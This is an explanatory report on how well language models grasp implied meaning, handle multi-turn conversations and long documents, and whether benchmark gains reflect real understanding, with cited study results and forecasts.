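If the friend would give this reply after 40% of poor performances and 5% of good ones, a listener who starts with even odds should end up 89% sure that the performance was poor. If Alex is a fine singer who performs poorly only one time in ten, the same reply should leave the listener undecided, at 47%.

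To fill in the formula, a listener has to imagine what else the speaker could have said. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models supply these alternatives. The models were good at proposing alternatives, but in evaluating them they did better on intuitive judgements than on formal ones.

### How a test scores what nobody said

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, someone asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and the other person replies "I have to work." Each exchange has two versions, one ending in "which means no" and the other in "which means yes". The model is correct if it gives the right version the higher probability.

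A test of cancellation compares a model's judgements before and after the implicature is cancelled. In an example from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), Bo offers to help and a friend replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which implies that Bo could buy them. The friend then adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now," which cancels that implication. A model recognises the implicature if it rates the implied statement as more likely to be true than false, and the cancellation if that probability falls after the second sentence.

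Human readers don't always agree on what a speaker implied, so an answer key for implicature is less certain than one for arithmetic. Five people answered each of Ruis and colleagues' items. They matched the key 86.2% of the time on average, and the best of them 92%. Some of their "errors" came from items with two defensible interpretations, and others from mistakes in the key. An earlier implicature test, part of BIG-Bench, excluded items judged ambiguous. Ruis and colleagues object that this makes the test too easy, since people often resolve such ambiguity without trouble.

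Experts also disagree about implicatures. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had two trained linguists judge whether the implicatures in a shared batch of about 50 items were plausible. The linguists agreed on 85% of the items, but mostly because they both accepted most of them. Both rejected only three of the 11 items that at least one of them rejected.

Researchers can keep such disagreement in the data by asking for ratings. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had five people rate each statement from 1 to 7 and counted an implicature as recognised if its rating was above the raters' own average. For a model, they counted it as recognised if the model gave the statement a probability above 50%. The human threshold was probably easier to meet, because half of the items that people rated included a sentence cancelling the implicature, which lowered the raters' averages.

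### Early results

Guessing scores 50% on the 600 exchanges. GPT-3 scored 57.7% without examples in the prompt, and no other model that had only been pretrained scored above 61%. GPT-4, which Ruis and colleagues added in 2023, scored 81.8%. It scored 86.5%, matching the average person, when the prompt contained examples with written-out reasoning.

Reasoning helped GPT-4 with exchanges like "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" "You can't rely on it", where the reply implies that there is a bus. Given five examples without reasoning, GPT-4 got this exchange wrong under all six prompt wordings, but with reasoning it was right under five of them.

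GPT-4's average score overstates how well it understands context, though. Some implicatures are nearly the same in every context. For example, "some" almost always suggests "not all". Others depend on the situation, as when someone declines a nightcap by saying they have to get up early. GPT-4's lead over a 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere came mostly from the first kind, and the two models scored about the same on the second.

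Ambiguity looked harder for GPT-4 than implicature. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 examples labelled by linguists. They counted a sentence as ambiguous if different conclusions followed from its different readings. For example, "The board went to the factory" follows from only one reading of the sentence about the strike. Crowd workers accepted only 32% of the disambiguations that GPT-4 wrote, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. Writing out each meaning is harder than choosing between yes and no, so the low acceptance rate doesn't show that GPT-4 understood ambiguity much less well than implicature.

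The best-known result on conversation comes from Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split each of 600 instructions into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one at a time. The instructions cover six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will give three hours, and must later revise this to five.

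Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores fell by an average of 39% when an instruction was split across several messages instead of given all at once. When the pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. In a smaller experiment with two models, spreading an instruction over two messages was enough to lower scores.

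Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times to separate "aptitude", the 90th percentile of the scores, from "unreliability", the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled, so they conclude that models mostly lose consistency rather than ability. But the measure is biased towards that conclusion, because on the four tasks marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect aptitude score. Even a large loss of ability would therefore show up mainly as unreliability on those tasks.

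Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. The user provided facts piecemeal over a conversation, then restated them all in one last message. GPT-4o scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. It had all the information it needed and could usually solve such problems, but the earlier exchange still lowered its score. Laban and Hayashi found that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong attempts.

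### Implicature, cancellation and silence in 2026

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested open models from three families as well as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Their 271 items include 144 short dialogues from existing tests and 50 passages from recorded telephone calls. In one call, a speaker says they live close to the golf course, which suggests that they play there, and then adds that the house is taking up their time.

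| | People | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Qwen 3 32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised implicature, short dialogues | 91% | 81% | 77% |
| Recognised implicature, telephone calls | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| Recognised cancellation, short dialogues | 97% | 82% | 95% |
| Recognised cancellation, telephone calls | 92% | 36% | 84% |

The models were clearly weaker on real conversation, but the scoring makes the exact figures hard to trust. The implied statement is always the right answer, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100% on recognition. The smallest Gemma 3 model accepted 92% of the telephone-call statements without being given the calls, and 70% with them. The smallest Qwen 3 model without reasoning always chose "false", so it scored zero on recognising every type of implicature.

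The cancellation scores of open and closed models aren't comparable either. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues could read exact probabilities from the open models, so any fall counted as a success. For the GPT models, they had to estimate the probability from ten sampled answers. If all ten were the same before and after the cancelling sentence, the item counted as a failure, even if the underlying probability had fallen. This may explain much of the gap between GPT-5.4's 36% and Qwen's 84%.

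Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, tested models on replies without words. In one item, A asks for help with moving house and B stays silent. The model has to choose among five interpretations, and the right one is that B is refusing indirectly. Other replies consist of an emoji or a described movement, such as pointing at a broken laptop. People scored 91% overall, compared with 73% for OpenAI's o3, 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 46% for GPT-4o. All three models scored above 80% when the replies were in words. Models did worst on silence, averaging 45%.

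Silence can also mean that someone didn't hear. The prompt told models to assume that both people were engaging faithfully, which makes refusal the best interpretation, though a debatable one. All of these commercial models were at least a generation old in 2026. Eo and Lim found that a few worked examples helped considerably, so part of the deficit may have come from a prompt that didn't make clear what kind of interpretation would count as correct.

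### Knowing the meaning but not acting on it

A model can recognise that an instruction is unclear and still guess when it should ask. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to separate recognising ambiguity from asking about it. A speaker tells the model to stack coloured blocks and sometimes leaves out the colour or the number. The natural inference is that the missing detail is the same as in the last structure. This inference is always right with a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but with another, Literal Lisa, it is right for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions, and the model learns the intended structure after every attempt.

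In one version of the game, models rated their confidence on a four-point scale. On incomplete instructions, average ratings were lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. On complete instructions, confidence stayed high with both speakers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini therefore treated Lisa's words as reliable, but not inferences from what she left out.

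In the other version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 10, and a question cost 5. If a guess is right with probability $p$, its expected score is $20p-10$. Asking and then building correctly scores 5, so a player should ask whenever $p$ is below 75%. That means always asking Lisa about incomplete instructions and never asking Pia. The payoffs below assume that the player makes no other mistakes:

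| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Ask about every incomplete instruction | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |

No model came close to the best strategy. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had tracked the speakers most closely, asked Lisa no questions. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude asked each about nine. A real player would need a few rounds to tell the speakers apart, but that doesn't explain why Gemini kept questioning Pia.

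The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. People asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's turns and 27.5% of Pia's, but these figures leave out the half of the participants who never asked anything. The participants who did ask lost no points for it and got no answers.

Even in office work, models vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026) tested three models on tasks with missing information in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.1 asked no questions in the block game, but its difference from GPT-5.2 here doesn't show progress between versions, because the tasks and the consequences of asking were different.

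Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *LHAW* (2026), which also uses incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models more often asked too few. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini asked about the items it was more likely to get wrong. Its accuracy on those items was 71% when it couldn't ask, compared with 91% overall. But giving the models human answers to their questions didn't improve their performance.

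When a model asks for needed information, the benchmark *AM-Bench* (October 2026) estimates the outcome of that run from the same model's average result on the fully specified task. This assumes that the user would answer completely and that the model would use the answer well. Judging by the evidence from the reference games, the second assumption is optimistic.

### What improves with size and what improves with training

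Larger models generally seem better at working out an unstated meaning. In a series of four instruction-tuned OpenAI models that Ruis and colleagues tested, scores rose with size from 56.5% to 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3%. The 2026 studies are harder to interpret. Two of them happen to include the same four Qwen 2.5 models:

| Qwen 2.5, number of weights | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
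|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicatures in telephone calls | 16% | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| The same statements without the calls | 20% | 16% | 42% | 46% |
| Non-verbal replies | 47% | 31% | 58% | 76% |

Scores on the telephone calls rise steadily with model size, but the largest model accepted about as many statements without the calls as with them, so its higher score may reflect a greater tendency to answer "true". In the Gemma 3 family, scores on the calls fell with size, from 70% to 56% to 46%, and so did the share of statements the models accepted without the calls. The non-verbal test avoids this problem by offering five interpretations, and scores on it rose with size, apart from a dip at 14 billion weights.

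Size improved models' behaviour in conversation much less. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights kept 62.5% of its single-message score, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote answers about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Post-training can improve how well a model understands meaning that depends on the conversation and on what is left unsaid. With five examples in the prompt, Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model scored 65.1% on Ruis and colleagues' test before instruction tuning and 75.4% after it. Only the tuning differed, so this comparison shows its effect more clearly than a comparison between different companies' models would.

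*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models specifically to infer unstated meanings. The model writes its own practice questions and discards the poorer half. It then answers the rest with a hint to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. Training on those answers without the hint teaches the model to consider these alternatives unprompted. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model judges whether its own answers are correct.

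Average scores on three tests rose by 5.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Qwen3-14B, and by similar amounts for small models from Google and OpenAI. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. In the Qwen models' wrong answers on one test, missed intentions fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15, but unsupported inferences didn't decrease. The models had apparently become better at thinking of alternative meanings but not at checking them, much as Tsvilodub and colleagues would predict.

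Reinforcement learning has helped most where a program can check the answer, which seemed to give precision an advantage over context-sensitivity. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage may be smaller than it appeared. Their automatic judge agreed with people on only 80% of a reviewed sample, yet training with it still produced gains. They tested no model with more than 20 billion weights, so the study doesn't show how much leading models would gain.

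Training also improves how models handle conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights to respond to an instruction given piecemeal over a conversation as they would if it were given all at once. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the losses to a mismatch between what users intend and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of a model's questions and the correctness of its answers.

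### Why the forecasts are weak

Ruis and colleagues made one of the few numerical projections about implicature. By extending a straight line through the two largest sizes in each of two model families, they projected that GPT-3 would reach the human average at 642 billion weights and Cohere's instruction-tuned model at 125 billion. In 2026, Park and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen3-14B, which scored 82.7% before their training and 86.5% after it, just above the human average. (Three repeat runs averaged 85.1%.) So a model with 14 billion weights roughly matched the human average, which the lower projection had put at 125 billion.

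The lines were drawn as if only size would change, but training changed as well. The comparison isn't perfect, because the exchanges have been public for years and may have been in Qwen's training data. It also provides little evidence about the best models. Qwen3-14B without special training scored only about a point above GPT-4's score from 2023, so the repeated test mainly shows that much smaller models can now do what GPT-4 did. Models have already reached the human average, and the best person scored 92%, so the test has little room left to measure further progress.

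Laban and Hayashi's experiment is the other measurement that has been repeated. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team reran it on newer models and reported in February 2026 that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and was only 10% to 20% on some programming tasks. *TurnWise* (2026), which uses a different test, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than it did with a single message.

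Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to receiving all the pieces in one message, whereas the 39% was relative to the original instruction. Measured against the combined pieces, the 2025 loss was about 36%, so the improvement may have been three points instead of six. If the loss kept falling by six points every nine months, it would disappear in about four years. At three points, it would take about eight. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who trains for this could instead remove most of the loss in a single release.

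The other tests give forecasters even less to extrapolate from. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested two successive GPT models released three months apart. With reasoning, recognition rose from 74% to 81% on the short dialogues and fell from 46% to 44% on the telephone calls. With only 50 calls, the standard error is about 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of several points. None of the 2026 studies reran Liu, Wu and colleagues' ambiguity test, so GPT-4's 32% remains a single data point.

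A capability index such as Epoch AI's can't fill the gap, because its 2025 version includes ambiguous pronouns and, through SuperGLUE, words with several senses, but no test of implicature, cancellation or conversations in which the user gives information piece by piece. The conversation test would be the easiest to turn into a regular series, because Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides the code to run it on any new model.

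## Understanding long documents

The conversations that Laban and Hayashi tested took up little of a model's context window. A company's contracts or a patient's medical file can take up far more. Developers advertise how much text their models accept, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout can take in 10 million tokens, or about 15,000 pages according to AI Central's *The million token models*. But Epoch AI estimated that Scout's accuracy on two tests of long texts falls below 80% at 464 tokens, or about one page.

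### Reading an effective length off a curve

The effective length is the longest text at which a model still answers accurately. To find it, researchers ask the same kind of question about texts of increasing length, plot accuracy against length, and see where the curve crosses a threshold $t$. If the model scores $s_1$ at length $\ell_1$ and a lower $s_2$ at the next length tested, $\ell_2$, a straight line between them on a logarithmic scale gives

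$$\log \ell^{*} = \log \ell_1 + \frac{s_1-t}{s_1-s_2}\,(\log \ell_2-\log \ell_1)$$

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested open models on questions about collections of documents. With 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents, Qwen3 Coder 480B scored 91.2%, 80.0% and 71.7%, and GLM 4.6 scored 93.3%, 85.8% and 37.7%. The formula then gives these effective lengths:

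| Accuracy required | Qwen3 Coder 480B | GLM 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37,000 tokens | 59,000 tokens |
| 85% | 69,000 tokens | 129,000 tokens |
| 80% | 128,000 tokens | 135,000 tokens |
| 75% | 167,000 tokens | 141,000 tokens |

GLM 4.6 has a longer effective length than Qwen if the user needs 90% accuracy, but a shorter one if 75% is enough. The lower GLM figures are rough, because its accuracy could have collapsed anywhere between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

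The threshold matters most when accuracy falls slowly as texts get longer. If a model loses 5 points each time the text doubles in length, lowering the threshold by 10 points quadruples its effective length. Likewise, a new model that scores 10 points higher at every length has four times the effective length of the old one. Large increases in effective length can therefore reflect fairly modest gains in accuracy.

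### From a planted sentence to a whole-text condition

Effective length also depends on what the model has to do with the text. The main kinds of test form a rough ladder:

| Task | Example in a long lease | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted sentence | "What is the parking fee?" The lease says, "The parking fee is €90." | Only the amount of text to search |
| Find it without shared keywords | "Which tenant keeps an animal?" The lease mentions Mr Okafor's greyhound. | Matching words no longer helps |
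| Combine scattered facts | "What does flat 12 pay in total?" Rent, parking and heating are on different pages. | One missed fact spoils the answer |
| Apply a condition to the whole text | "Which clauses let the landlord enter without notice?" | Every clause needs checking, including near misses |

The first kind goes back to Greg Kamradt's "needle in a haystack" test of 2023. RULER, from 2024, added tasks that involve following a chain of facts or collecting many of them. Roig recounts that many models with stated windows of 32,000 tokens or more did poorly on it at that length. NoLiMa, from 2025, reduced the overlap in wording between the question and the planted sentence, so that a model has to infer the connection. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and others, showed that models had trouble using information in the middle of a long text. A test that always puts the answer near the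 beginning or end can therefore overstate a model's effective length.

### Steady decline, then a split

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens, doubling the length at each step. The tasks include retrieval, collecting scattered facts, answering questions, understanding code and remembering long conversations. To avoid choosing a threshold, they average each accuracy curve over the whole range of lengths:

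$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_i(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

This replaces the threshold with a weighting. Each interval is twice as long as the one before, so the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up half of the average. An overall score then combines the results and penalises weak ones.

| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens | Loss |
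|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60% |

Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of length. Beyond that, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued to decline gradually, while GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000.

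The testing method partly caused some of these sharp drops. When a text exceeded a model's window, the testing program cut out the middle, so the model may never have received the answer. These cuts don't seem to explain all of GLM-4.7's drop. Roig ran that model with a limit of 200,000 tokens, so the program had to remove at most about a quarter of a 256,000-token text, yet the score fell by three quarters. In Roig's own tests, where the model received the full text, its accuracy also fell, from 83% at 128,000 tokens to 57% at 200,000.

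The losses also varied by task within a single model. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 when Huang and colleagues included the longer texts, but the model still scored 98 at learning to label items from examples in the prompt. A forecast of "long-context ability" could be right about one of these tasks and badly wrong about the other.

### The same length, a harder question

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, kept the length at about 128,000 tokens and made the task harder. The model receives a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters and has to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. In one variation, the list also contains eight near misses, each with two neighbouring strings swapped.

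| Task, with high reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five ordered strings | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the five, with near misses scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find the five, with near misses close by | 98% | 70% | 64% |

Most failures occurred because the models reached the limit of 16,000 output tokens before finding an answer. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the five strings 92% of the time. But when Jain and Velingker fitted 60,000 shorter strings into the same number of tokens, its accuracy fell to 10%.

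The task is artificial, and a short computer program would solve every version. Near misses also lowered scores less in lists of words from real documents, where Opus fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. Still, a lawyer looking for the one clause that meets every condition will often find several that meet all but one, so the effect is worth testing on ordinary prose.

Newer models have nearly solved simple retrieval. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and others on texts of 512,000 tokens. The models made few mistakes when recalling stated facts. But when they had to track something that changed throughout the text, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Yen and colleagues had told the models not to solve these problems with code, a restriction an ordinary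 user would have no reason to impose.

A few results are available for the models of late 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which requires combining information from long, fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.7%. A single pass rate doesn't separate the difficulty due to the length of the records from the difficulty due to the medicine.

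### Answers that aren't in the documents

A model can also make up an answer when the documents contain none. Roig measured this by using templates to generate documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers are known and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions are about people or companies that don't appear in the documents, so any specific answer is made up.

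The study processed 172 billion tokens and covered 35 open models. Of these, 26 could handle inputs of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and their overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points from the shorter length to the longer. The drop was 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 and 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Invented answers were common even in the shorter collections. At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of the questions about missing entities or details, but the median model did so for about a quarter. At 128,000 tokens, the rate was higher for 19 of the 26 models, though the median change was only about 4 percentage points. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested had rates of at least 10%, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 14% to 70%. These rates are best cases, because Roig reported each model at the randomness setting that produced the fewest inventions.

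A model that is good at finding facts may still invent answers when the facts are missing. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly at 32,000 tokens, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions about missing information. A forecast based on retrieval scores would miss that weakness. Roig tested no closed models, so these rates are weak evidence about the best systems available.

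### Length or reasoning?

The remaining errors could come from length itself, if irrelevant text distracts a model from the relevant passages, or from reasoning, because longer texts often require more of it. For example, totaling all the invoices in a document takes more work when there are 300 than when there are 50.

Roig's results for Qwen3 Coder 480B suggest that both the length of the text and the work of combining documents affect accuracy. As the text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, accuracy on questions about a single document fell by 11 points, although those questions needed no more facts than before. Accuracy on questions that combine documents fell by 32 points. If the 11-point drop reflects the difficulty of searching more text, then length accounts for roughly a third of the 32-point drop, and the extra work of combining documents accounts for the rest.

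Research on AI agents points more strongly to reasoning. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents repaired web applications, and some tasks required several repairs that depended on one another. As the depth of these dependencies rose from one to eight, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. The typical prompt also grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens, but most of that growth came by depth four, and scores kept falling after that. Scores also tended to fall with depth among runs with prompts of similar length.

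*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also attributes agents' decline to the number of dependent steps. Each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success by about a third. When the agents could keep only limited context, each doubling cut the odds in half. These results suggest that small errors compound over a long task, as they do over a long list of conditions. They don't prove that context length is harmless, since the shortened context may have left out something the agents needed.

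The best evidence that length itself hurts performance comes from tasks that should get easier with more text. In one of Yen and colleagues' tests, a model reads many of a chess player's games and predicts the player's next move. More games contain more information about the player's style, but scores on tasks of this type only sometimes rose at moderate lengths and fell at long ones.

In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) held the relevant passage constant and added unrelated text. As the total grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57% on questions answerable from one passage and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that combine facts. However, they kept only one short excerpt around each answer, which may have omitted other facts needed for the second kind of question. They suggest that a model's attention to the relevant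 text shrinks in proportion to that text's share of the total. Accuracy on the simpler questions fell by only a tenth, whereas it would have fallen to about an eighth of its initial level if it were proportional to attention.

Recent models seem to lose little accuracy from length alone when the task is to find a stated fact. They lose more when they must compare many parts of a long text, probably mostly because of the amount of reasoning required. A longer context window should therefore help much more with finding a clause than with checking a whole contract for contradictions.

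### How fast windows and usable length have grown

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. Growth soon fell below that trend. Extrapolating from a million tokens in June 2025 gives about 13 million by March 2026, or more than 5 million at the low end of the interval. But according to AI Central, none of the five leading models that reached a million tokens in early 2026 exceeded it. Llama 4 Scout had already reached 10 million in April 2025.

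Epoch AI found even faster growth in the input length at which models reach 80% accuracy. It averaged this length over Fiction.LiveBench, a set of questions about long stories, and MRCR, in which a model must reproduce one passage from a long conversation that contains similar ones. The best result rose from about 6,900 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 877,000 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The fitted trend was a 3,000-fold increase per year, with an interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

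Such a wide interval is of little use for forecasting, and the individual estimates are unstable too. Epoch's table has two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with effective lengths of 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. Fiction.LiveBench stopped at 192,000 tokens, so some of the longest estimates are extrapolations. Epoch used MRCR's easiest setting, which has a single similar passage as a distraction. With seven such passages, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

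That harder setting has become a common test at a million tokens, but its scores don't follow a steady trend. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, while *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 76% and GPT-5.4 36.6%. CodingFleet, a software vendor, later reported 74.0% for GPT-5.5 but only 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. A forecaster who expected Anthropic's scores to keep rising after Opus 4.6 would have overestimated the next release's score by more than 40 points.

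### Extrapolating the cost of length

Huang and colleagues ran successive models on the same tests, so their results form a better-controlled series. For each OpenAI model, the drop in score between inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and inputs of up to a million is a rough measure of the effect of length. The drop was 15.5 points for GPT-5.2, 10.2 for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for GPT-5.5, so it shrank by about a third each time.

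If that trend continued, the drop would be about 4.6 points for GPT-5.6 and 3 points for GPT-6. With three major releases a year after that, it would be below one point by the end of 2027. Huang and colleagues tested neither model, so running their tests on both would check the first two predictions.

This extrapolation rests on three models and assumes that each release removes the same share of the remaining drop in performance on long texts. Other companies' results suggest how uncertain that share is. The drop shrank by only a tenth between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but by nearly two thirds between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Part of OpenAI's early improvement also came from a larger context window. *Long Context Benchmarks* puts GPT-5.2's limit at 256,000 tokens, so the testing program would have shortened the longest texts for that model.

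If the extrapolation is right and the drop in scores on longer texts disappears, a model would handle a million tokens as well as it handles shorter texts, but it would still make many of the same mistakes. The three models' scores up to 128,000 tokens barely changed, at 73.7, 73.4 and 74.6. The drop could also return on a harder set of tests, since this series leaves out the tasks on which Yen and colleagues' models did worst.

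Economics could also slow progress. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that in March 2026 Google charged more for prompts above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI for those above 272,000, while Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge. According to AINews' *Context Drought*, context windows have stayed near a million tokens because of a shortage of memory chips. Training on longer texts also has limits. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that performance levelled off or began to decline once the training window was 15 to 32 times as long as the typical test item.

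A new model design could change the trend in either direction. In Roig's study, Qwen3 Next 80B lost 11 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, the smallest loss of any model tested at both lengths. Roig suggests that its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, may help. But Qwen3 Coder 480B also has that design, and it lost almost 20 points. Qwen3 Next also lost 35% of its score in Huang and colleagues' tests when texts of up to a million tokens were included.

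External memory could make the context window less important. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes as its window fills and search earlier text when used in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. So far, such aids don't seem to replace a large window entirely. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 long tasks, and gave both versions the same files and means of keeping notes. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

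## Whether higher scores show better understanding

Scores on a reading test can rise for reasons that have little to do with reading. People who forecast a rise from 80% to 90% usually mean that models will read better, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In MNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT was right about 84% of the time. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that BERT relied on the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. MNLI's training data favored this shortcut, since pairs that fit it outnumbered pairs that broke it by about eight to one.

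The HANS test contains 30,000 pairs of sentences. A model that assumes a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words will be wrong on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. On pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, BERT was right no more than about a fifth of the time in any of the test's three groups, while guessing would have been right half the time.

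A simple formula shows how a shortcut inflates a score:

$$s = w + (1-w)c$$

Here $w$ is the share of items the model really works out, and $c$ is the share of the remaining items on which the shortcut gives the right answer. If $c$ is 0.8, a model that works out nothing scores 80%, and one that works out half the items scores 90%. A rise from 60% to 80% could come entirely from learning the shortcut better. On items where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer, the score is $w$, which is why tests like HANS are useful.

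For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) then trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A perfect forecast of the MNLI score would have been almost no help in predicting whether a given copy could distinguish subject from object.

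HANS is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far larger and may have been trained on examples like these. But models still use shortcuts. In Yoon and colleagues' negation test, recent models often gave the usual answer despite the "not".

### Test items in the training data

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Developers often look for it by searching the data for long strings of words from the test, which misses rewritten copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues demonstrated this by training a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on reworded MMLU questions, which raised its score from about 55% to 86%, roughly GPT-4's level. Because they contaminated the model deliberately, this increase is close to a worst case.

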